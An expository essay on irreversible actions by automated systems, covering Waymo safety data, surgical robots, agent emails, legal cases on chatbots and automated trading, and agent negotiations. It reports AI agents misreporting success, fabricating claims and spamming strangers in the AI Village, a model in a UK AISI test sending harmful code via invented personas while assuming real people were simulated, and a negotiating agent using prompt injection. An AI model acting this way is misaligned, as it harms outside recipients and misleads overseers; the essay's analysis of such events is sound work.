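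The reduction depends heavily on the city. It is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mostly because the estimated human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, not just careful, attentive ones.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and published the data needed to repeat the work. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. There is strong evidence that these cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets.

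The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and Waymo does not report a separate rate for them because it has not driven enough miles. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, that limit would be about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record would barely show that Waymo's cars were less likely to cause deaths.

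An average over past miles can also hide a new danger, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. Suppose an update causes one extra serious crash per million miles, the fleet drives 5 million miles a week, and the company takes two weeks to find the fault. The update would cause about 10 serious crashes, and during those two weeks the cars would be about five times as dangerous as human drivers. Yet the fleet's overall total would rise only from 3 serious crashes to 13, leaving its crash rate 78 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's analysis mostly pools all its software versions, and Waymo uses separate tests to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

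In the terms of the low-stakes setting, the harm from one driving decision is limited to one crash, terrible as that is for the victims. The greater danger to the public is a fault shared by many cars, which can keep causing harm until someone corrects it. A company can reduce that danger by releasing an update to a few cars first and being able to withdraw it quickly.

Waiting for better evidence also causes harm, since people continue to crash in the meantime. Waymo cites a model by the research organisation RAND in which introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting until they were much safer. In terms of the theory of irreversible investment, the loss from delay here outweighs the value of learning more.

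### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, on Highway 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department concluded that earlier corrective actions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

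Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once before in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo also issued two safety recalls on a single day, and one still had no fix at the end of November (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

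Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so the ban does not contradict the 82 per cent figure. Its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a useful statistical test. The regulator therefore had to judge from individual incidents, which pointed to a fault that several cars shared.

Waymo said that there was no collision at the construction site and nobody was hurt. A near miss like this is valuable because it reveals a fault before the fault does lasting harm. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. The ban works like a holding period for a whole category of decisions, since nobody could have reviewed them one at a time.

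### Clipping and cutting a duct

Unlike a car in traffic, a surgical robot can usually stop without risking a collision, so surgery leaves more room for caution before an irreversible step. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on part of a gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy), using organs from dead pigs. The robot completed this part on all eight gallbladders without human intervention, and it had not encountered any of them in training. It took longer than a human surgeon, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

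The system has two parts. One processes the camera images and outputs a short instruction in words, such as to clip the left tube or move the right gripper away. The other turns the instruction into movements. Both learned by imitating people, who had performed each task many times by remote control.

An artery and a duct that carries bile connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of clipping and cutting these two tubes into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder and pulls it to expose the tubes. It then puts two clips close together near the bottom of the duct and a third near the top, returning to its starting position after each one so that someone can load another. A person then swaps the clip applier for scissors, and the robot cuts the duct. The clips keep the cut ends from leaking. The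 robot then clips and cuts the artery in the same way. In total, the tasks are one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns.

| Movement | What can be done if it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Grasping the gallbladder | Let go and grasp again, unless the tissue has torn |
| Placing the open clip applier around a tube | Pull back and aim again |
| Closing a clip | Add another clip, or remove this one and risk damaging the tube |
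| Placing the open scissors around a tube | Pull back and aim again |
| Closing the scissors | No second attempt; a surgeon may be able to repair the damage |

Almost all of the robot's movements therefore allow a retry. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the robot missing the gallbladder, overshooting a tube and placing the clip applier around both tubes. Each time, the part that issues instructions detected the error and corrected it before the clip closed. The robot needed these corrections to finish all eight operations, but they could not undo a cut in the wrong place.

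The training data has the same gap. To reuse each organ, the team practised with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully close, and made a real clip or cut only in the last repetition. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 organs. With two tubes per organ, at most 68 demonstrations can have included a real cut. The demonstrations of recovery began with an instrument in the wrong place, not with a tube already cut by mistake. Data like this teaches the approach to an irreversible step efficiently, but teaches almost nothing about what to do afterwards.

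People also did some of the most important work before the robot started. They cleared away tissue until both tubes were visible, and excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. In a patient, a safe cut depends on the surgeon first identifying the tubes correctly. One of the worst errors is to mistake the main bile duct for the duct that leads to the gallbladder, and unusual anatomy makes this mistake more likely.

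Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a high failure rate. A robot that fails in 30 per cent of operations would still have about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the robot cuts the wrong tube in fewer than 1 in 200 operations, a team would need about 600 operations without that error. Waymo could drive millions of miles at a low risk per mile, but a surgical team can't operate on hundreds of patients before it has good reason to think the robot is safe.

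### From dead organs to living animals

Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot operated on a live pig in 2022, but it followed a fixed plan on specially marked tissue, according to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025). In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot controlled by a learned model removed the appendix from live rabbits, using an electric current to burn through tissue.

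The model finished the operation in three of four rabbits. It controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds in each, and the current was on for 3 to 5 seconds of that. In the fourth rabbit, one robotic arm was in an awkward position when the model was due to take over, and a separate controller stopped the arm before any of the model's commands reached tissue.

The model issued five commands per second, so it would have sent about 23 during the longest period the current was on. A surgeon can't approve each of those commands, just as a remote helper can't approve each turn of a steering wheel. The researchers relied on automatic limits instead. For example, the robot would have stopped if an instrument had strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it entered the body and had to pivot. The largest error that day was 0.84 millimetres.

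This is still far from ordinary practice. Most commercial surgical robots have no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Reports of robot surgery can also give the wrong impression of who is operating. When humanoid robots removed a gallbladder from a live pig in 2026, people controlled them remotely (American College of Surgeons, *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery*, 2026).

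### Tasks that allow another attempt

Outside the operating theatre, robots can easily redo many handling tasks, such as refolding a shirt or moving a box they put on the wrong shelf. Cutting, pouring and gluing are harder to undo because they change the material or how its parts are joined. For example, a robot can't lengthen a plank it has cut too short or remove milk it has mixed into batter.

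Such tasks often allow errors in one direction. A carpenter who cuts a plank slightly too long can trim it, and a cook can add more salt but can't remove it. A robot can therefore stop short of its target, measure and make up the difference in small steps. Other errors can be corrected only for a limited time. Glued parts can still slide until the glue sets, so a robot may be able to correct their alignment if it checks after ten seconds, but not if it checks an hour later.

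To retry, a robot must also notice that something has gone wrong. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in a benchmark with 11 types of task, including handling liquids in a laboratory, controlling household devices and building with LEGO bricks. It tests language models together with a harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The benchmark is about physical action, but its robot arms and bricks are simulated.

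In the LEGO building task, a model had to direct two robot arms to assemble a given structure. Every brick had to be within 3 millimetres and 10 degrees of its correct position, and the structure had to stand unsupported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50 per cent of cases with one harness and 10 per cent with another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 25 per cent with its best harness, and no other combination of model and harness exceeded 12.5 per cent. Several combinations reached 70 or 80 per cent on a related task that let the model choose its own design.

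LEGO bricks can be taken apart, so irreversibility doesn't explain the low scores. The models often failed to detect that two bricks were overlapping instead of locked together, even from several camera angles. In one case, the bottom brick had turned upside down, and Opus 5 moved it back into place without turning it over, then kept building on it. In another, the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres, but the model reported that it had fixed the problem and planned its next placement at the old location.

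Dai and colleagues looked at ten cases of this type for each model. GPT-6 recovered in four and Opus 5 in five. These counts are rough, because the listed outcomes add up to six for GPT-6 and eleven for Opus 5 instead of ten. Even so, a system that misses its own errors this often benefits little from being able to try again. An unnoticed error also takes more work to correct with each new layer, so a task can become hard to reverse in practice even though every movement is reversible.

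Timing caused similar trouble in the household tasks. Fifteen of these required the model to act or check a device at the right time. Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in ten of them with its best harness, and GPT-6 Astra did so in eight. A model often scheduled an action but did not achieve the required result by the deadline, and repeating the action later could not undo the delay.

The benchmark is more forgiving than a real workshop in at least one way, because the software in its board games puts a piece back if the robot fails to move it properly and lets the model try again. A real accident, such as knocking over a cup of coffee, can't be reset like this. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model can perceive and plan physical work than of how much damage it would do.

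### Moving failures into simulation

A simulator calculates how objects move and touch, and a developer can undo any action exactly by restoring an earlier state. A robot can therefore practise the same cut a million times, and its mistakes use up only computing time. A surgical robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) learned this way and then performed real surgical tasks without further physical training, according to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). The team later tested it in live animals.

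Simulation can also help study events too rare for a statistical record. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about deaths that the miles driven so far can't.

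But these reconstructions begin with crashes that people caused. They can show that a driverless car avoids human errors, such as speeding, but they don't reveal errors that only a driverless car would make. Three cars entering the same closed lane is probably one of those errors. Engineers can add such an error to the simulator and test every later version against it, but only after somebody has thought of it or observed it.

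A simulation's physics can also be wrong. The tasks that allow no retry are often the hardest to simulate, because cutting, pouring and gluing change the shape of a material or the way its parts connect. A brick keeps its shape when a gripper lifts it, but living tissue stretches, tears and bleeds. A robot trained in an inaccurate simulation may learn a movement that works only in that simulation, as happened with the laboratory robot's dye dilution.

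Developers therefore move to the real world in stages. Waymo uses closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads before it expands its service. Surgical researchers can test on a simulator, then on dead organs, and then on living animals. Each stage can reveal errors that the previous one could not, but failures also have more serious consequences. An error that appears only in human patients will still be present at the first human operation.

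## Messages sent to people outside the organisation

Many people already give AI agents access to their email. *Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes reports of agents that read everything in an account, draft some replies for approval, send others on their own, and confirm or decline meetings.

Once a message arrives, the recipient knows what it says, may act on it and may hold the sender to it. Suppose a shop's agent tells a customer that they can return a coat until the end of March, when the real deadline is in February. The customer may buy the coat because of that answer and expect a refund on 30 March. Within a company, a manager can at least tell staff to disregard a mistaken message, but nobody has that authority over a customer or a stranger.

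### What each remedy restores

The only complete remedy is to stop the message before it leaves. Gmail's "undo send" delays each email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds so the sender can cancel it (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). Google introduced the feature as an experiment in 2009 and made it official in 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Gmail now officially lets you ‘Undo Send’ those really embarrassing e-mails*). After the delay, the sender cannot recall the message (University of Michigan, *Recall an Email with Undo Send*).

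Microsoft Outlook's recall command tries to delete a message from the recipient's mailbox, but it generally works only if both people use the same organisation's email system, so it is little help with messages to outsiders.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Undo send | Everything, because nobody has received the message | Nothing is lost except a few seconds |
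| Recall | The mailbox as it was | The ignorance of anyone who has read or copied the message |
| Correction | Accurate information, if the recipient reads it | Decisions the recipient has already made |
| Apology | Some goodwill | The recipient's time, or money lost through an error |
| Payment | Losses that have a price | Time, trust and missed opportunities |

A 30-second delay before an email goes out is often long enough for a person to notice a wrong address and cancel. It helps less when an agent is sending the emails, unless somebody is watching. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reports six emails received from one agent within a minute. If a person had checked the outbox at the end of that minute, a 30-second delay would have let them stop only about half of the emails. A longer delay would help with email but not in a live chat, where the customer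 is waiting for an answer.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that they could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the same reply linked to a page with a rule excluding applications after travel.

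Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later. They applied for the reduction on 17 November, and the airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada told the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed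 out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which page to trust. The airline relied on its contract terms too, but didn't supply a copy of them.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A company can therefore avoid this kind of claim if it corrects a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. Here, the airline would have had to do so within hours, because Moffatt bought the first ticket the same day.

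Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees. Money was a fairly good remedy because the main loss was the difference between two fares. But the remedy took 15 months, and Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice if they had known they would have to pay the full price.

One such case is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with many customers. If it misled 20 customers a week for 12 weeks before anyone noticed, and each lost 650 dollars, they would lose 156,000 dollars in total.

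Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the decision matters. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thinks the tribunal's analysis was superficial but expects many similar disputes. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) still took it as the starting point for considering the same question in South Africa more than two years later.

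A German court has since reached a similar conclusion about AI-written search summaries. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, as Rivers had rejected the argument about the other web page. The publishers were the subjects of the false statements, whereas Moffatt was the recipient, so the ruling does not directly settle what a company owes a misled customer. Both rulings held the company liable, though, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that regulators and insurers are also making businesses pay for their chatbots' false statements.

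### The AI Village's emails

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which was answering a question, the agents in the AI Village wrote to people who had not asked them anything. The Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals.

In one two-week period in 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that most contained errors or inventions, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The agents had built a tool for finding welfare benefits, which the charity Heifer International twice declined to use. But one agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" it, and the agents later told other charities by email that Heifer was using it. To correct such a claim,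 the organisers would have to write to everyone who received it, and Heifer couldn't do so itself without knowing who they were.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) is the organisers' record of a task they gave ten agents on 22 December 2025. They asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could, and to count only those that the recipient confirmed they appreciated. The record includes a narrative written by a Claude model, which may contain mistakes. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. Two agents sent 35 emails on the first day. A running tally of "verified" acts reached 118 by Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, but the narrative mentions only one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

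The agents had come to use "verified" to mean that the email had gone out. They looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for a copy in the Sent folder. Gmail shows an "Undo" button beside that notice, so the agents were taking the notice as proof of success when it also marked their last chance to cancel the email.

One of the emails thanked Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously in public. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the Village's logs. The agent sent the email about six minutes after finding Pike's address. It was interrupted three times in between, and each time it posted an update saying that it had not yet sent the email. A reviewer would have had time to stop it, but the organisers had not assigned one.

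Other recipients complained directly. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people wasn't kindness. An apology is an awkward remedy because it is another email from a sender the recipient doesn't want to hear from.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the Village, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted little time but that people had reacted more negatively than the team expected. If each of 157 recipients spent two minutes on an email, the total would be about five hours, so the stakes were low by that measure. Willison's objection was that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Some people also blamed Anthropic, which makes the Claude models but had no part in the experiment.

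On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began to prepare contributions to other people's software instead, and 37 minutes later the organisers banned unsolicited code and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval system, which Binksmith describes in *How the AI Village works*. Before an agent contacts a real person, it must submit the recipient and the text, and staff approve the message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. The organisers took over this judgement because the agents often overestimated a message's value or ignored it.

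The system relies on the agents to ask for approval. Willison noted that disabling their email accounts would not be enough either, since an agent with a web browser could register a new one. Agents don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first. Most spam would still need approval, but the requirement would not have helped Moffatt, who had asked the chatbot a question.

These events show what agents can do with an email account, but they don't measure how often agents do it. Tekofsky makes the same reservation in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, because the Village has one instance of each model and no controlled comparison. Agents outside the Village also send unsolicited messages. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier received two, one of them from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their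 Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reprints that message.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested seven models on a simulated computer network. Unlike the AI Village's organisers, it did not intend its agents to deal with the outside world, but it had left internet access on so that they could download tools. It had also turned off filters that normally prevent misuse.

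AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, the maintainer of a real software project received harmful code, along with messages from invented people urging the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people's vigilance.

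AISI stopped the runs within an hour of discovering the problem. By then, agents had been acting on the live internet for up to three days. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. The notices corrected the users' beliefs about who had written to them, but the users couldn't get back the time they had spent. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people might have installed it, and deleting the original would not have removed their copies.

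Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results.

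An agent that assumes its recipients are fictional has no reason to treat sending a message as irreversible, so its own judgement about whether they are real is a poor safeguard. Tekofsky noticed a milder form of this assumption in the AI Village, where newer agents more often assumed that they were in training or a test. A more reliable safeguard is to prevent the agent from contacting outsiders unless the work requires it. AISI has begun to restrict internet access in this way and to add monitoring that can block an action during a test. It cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

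### Conversations and formal notices

Outreach, customer support and scheduling involve repeated exchanges. A salesperson doesn't know what to write next until the customer replies, and an assistant can't set a meeting time before asking who is free.

Some messages in such an exchange are riskier than others. A question such as "Which flight are you on?" commits the company to almost nothing, whereas the customer may rely on a statement about a price, refund or deadline. A company can let its agent ask questions freely and have software insert the exact policy text when the answer concerns money. In Moffatt's case, this would have meant controlling one sentence. Scheduling mistakes are easier to undo, since people can usually move a meeting until somebody has bought a train ticket to attend it.

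In outreach, the sender can start with a small batch and wait for replies before sending more. If 3 per cent of recipients would complain, the 35 emails that two agents sent on 22 December would have had about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one complaint. But a small batch helps only if the agent reads the replies and doesn't take silence for approval. Binksmith writes that the Village's agents often don't bother to read incoming email.

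A reply can also be irreversible for the person who sends it. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes press inquiries from apparently machine-generated reporters, whose site published quotations from real people. Someone who answers such an inquiry can't take back what they said after learning that the reporter doesn't exist.

Sending a formal notice, such as a landlord's notice to end a tenancy, is a single irreversible step at the end of the work. A lawyer can check the dates and wording beforehand, and holding the letter for a day does little harm unless a deadline is close. The same is true of some offers and acceptances, although their terms may come out of a long negotiation.

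### How many conversations involve no person

Agents now conduct many customer conversations from beginning to end, but the share is uncertain. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) describes AI handling of routine customer service as fairly common. The payments firm Klarna, one of the few large companies to disclose its own figure, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats, or 2.3 million conversations, in the assistant's first month. In 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person. One company's figure from 2024 can't establish the share for 2026 or for other industries.

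Such figures also don't measure whether the answers were right. A conversation can end without an employee stepping in because the AI agent solved the problem, because the customer gave up or because the customer believed a wrong answer. Moffatt's chat would have counted as one that needed no employee.

From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes, or to call them back. This helps customers who know that they need a person. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by telephone on the day of the first booking to find out how large the reduction would be, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against applying after travel.

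## Negotiations, contracts and payments

Some conversations with customers and suppliers end in a deal. Each message in the negotiation reveals something about what the sender wants, and accepting an offer also creates obligations that neither party can cancel alone.

### What a bargain gives away

Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 dollars on a used bicycle, and the seller would take anything above 70. Neither knows the other's limit. If the agent opens at 75, it can later claim that it can't go above 80, and the seller may believe it. If it opens at 90, that claim isn't credible, because a buyer with a limit of 80 would never offer 90. The seller now has little reason to accept less than 90. Buying at 90 instead of 80 leaves the agent 10 dollars under its limit instead of 20, so the opening offer has halved its gain before there is any contract.

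The agent can still withdraw the offer. In common-law countries such as England, people can usually withdraw an offer at any time before the other party accepts it, even if they promised to keep it open, unless the other party gave something in return for that promise. Withdrawing the offer prevents the seller from accepting it, but the seller still knows that the buyer was willing to pay 90.

The chance to withdraw an offer can also end before the sender realises it. In the English case Byrne v Van Tienhoven (1880), a firm in Cardiff posted an offer to buyers in New York on 1 October and a withdrawal on 8 October. The buyers received the offer on 11 October and accepted by telegram, nine days before the withdrawal reached them. The court held that they had a contract, because a withdrawal has no effect until it arrives. A withdrawal sent by email arrives sooner, but an agent on the other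 side may accept the offer within a second. An agent that wants one bicycle and makes binding offers to ten sellers could end up buying ten. It can avoid this by asking for prices instead of making offers, or by stating that no deal is final until its owner confirms it.

Once someone accepts an offer, either party can get out of the contract with the other's consent or on a legal ground such as fraud. Otherwise, a party can get out only by breaking the contract and paying damages. Payment is a separate step that may come before or after delivery, and how easily the payer can get the money back depends on how they paid.

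Bargaining involves repeated steps followed by a single final acceptance. A person can read the complete terms before the agent accepts them, but by then the agent may already have revealed the worst terms it would accept.

### When being bound is an advantage

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller can get only 16,000 from anyone else. Any price in between would benefit both. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit 5,000 dollars for paying more than 16,000. A price of 17,000 would then cost the buyer 22,000 in total, so the seller can see that the buyer will refuse it.

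The bet is useful only because the buyer can't undo it. If they could, the seller would wait for them to do so. The buyer therefore wants the bet to be irreversible. But the seller may have made a similar commitment to accept no less than 18,000, in which case the sale would fail even though both parties could have gained from it.

This works even if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the agent that opened at 90 for the bicycle could still get it for 80 by binding itself to forfeit 25 dollars if it paid more. A company could do something similar by giving its agent a fixed limit and no way to ask for a higher one. But the other side has to be able to verify the limit, since any agent can claim to have no authority to go higher.

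### Quoine v. B2C2

On 19 April 2017, computer programs made 13 cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price on an exchange run by Quoine, a Singapore company. Quoine also used a program to post most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. Six days before the trades, Quoine had changed some passwords without updating that program. The program stopped working, and the exchange slowly ran out of offers.

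With so few prices left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay loans of the cryptocurrency ether. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was a trading firm, B2C2, whose software normally based its prices on other offers on the exchange. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few offers to use. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin.

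Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, which was technically easy because it controlled the accounts. But under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract. They ruled that a contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no person knew about it. Quoine had put a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not told users that this changed their contract.

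Quoine also argued that the two customers had mistakenly believed they would be trading near the market price. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority held that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, but not about the terms of the trades.

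Even if the counterparties' mistake had counted, B2C2 would have had to know about it, or at least have reason to know. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known from when he wrote the code until the trades. They asked whether he had realised that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the majority agreed. They also refused to give the parties a chance to review the trades afterwards, since the parties had chosen a way of trading that didn't include one.

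The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money once it knew about the error, since Quoine could correct it without apparent harm to others.

Mance's approach would have produced a fairer result in this case, but it becomes harder to apply as time passes. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, but the buyers could have suffered if someone had tried to unwind their purchases too. Under the majority's approach, an exchange that wants to cancel absurd trades needs to put a clear rule in its contract beforehand. It could also have its software reject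 any order priced at more than, say, ten times the last trade's price.

It is uncertain how the decision applies to agents built on language models, which can respond differently to the same input. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin, but no programmer chooses each price that a language model offers. The law article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for systems that operate without human involvement. A company is unlikely to escape a contract just by blaming its agent, as Air Canada tried with its chatbot, but a court would have to find another way to decide what the company knew.

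### Deals made by agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a model first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

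In the experiment, the agents closed deals without anyone approving them first. One person's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He would probably have noticed if the agent had asked him before buying it. Anthropic says the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which deals were not binding. In two of them, each participant had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got 2.68 dollars more as a seller and paid 2.45 dollars less as a buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was 12 dollars. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for 65 dollars, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for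 38 dollars.

People did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Human approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because a person who can recognise an unwanted snowboard may still accept a poor price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models in simulated consumer purchases, as well as agents that overspent or agreed to unreasonable deals.

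An agent's instructions can also affect how a negotiation turns out. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 simulated negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. People could revise their instructions beforehand but did not approve individual deals. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they made, while dominant agents got more out of theirs.

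The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting instructions in its messages to make the other model disobey its own. It got its opponents to reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. An agent can lose its whole bargaining position this way in one reply. The opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The agent with the best combined results prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and used safeguards to hide it from its opponent. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time.

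*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models negotiate over groceries and found that agents that knew the other side's limit got a worse price, although in theory they should get a better one. Each model played 320 simulated negotiations of up to six rounds, and nearly all ended in a deal. The gain to be divided was the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the seller got 29 per cent of this gain, and the buyer got 70 per cent. The other four models showed the same pattern. The informed agent tended to give way when its uninformed opponent made ambitious offers.

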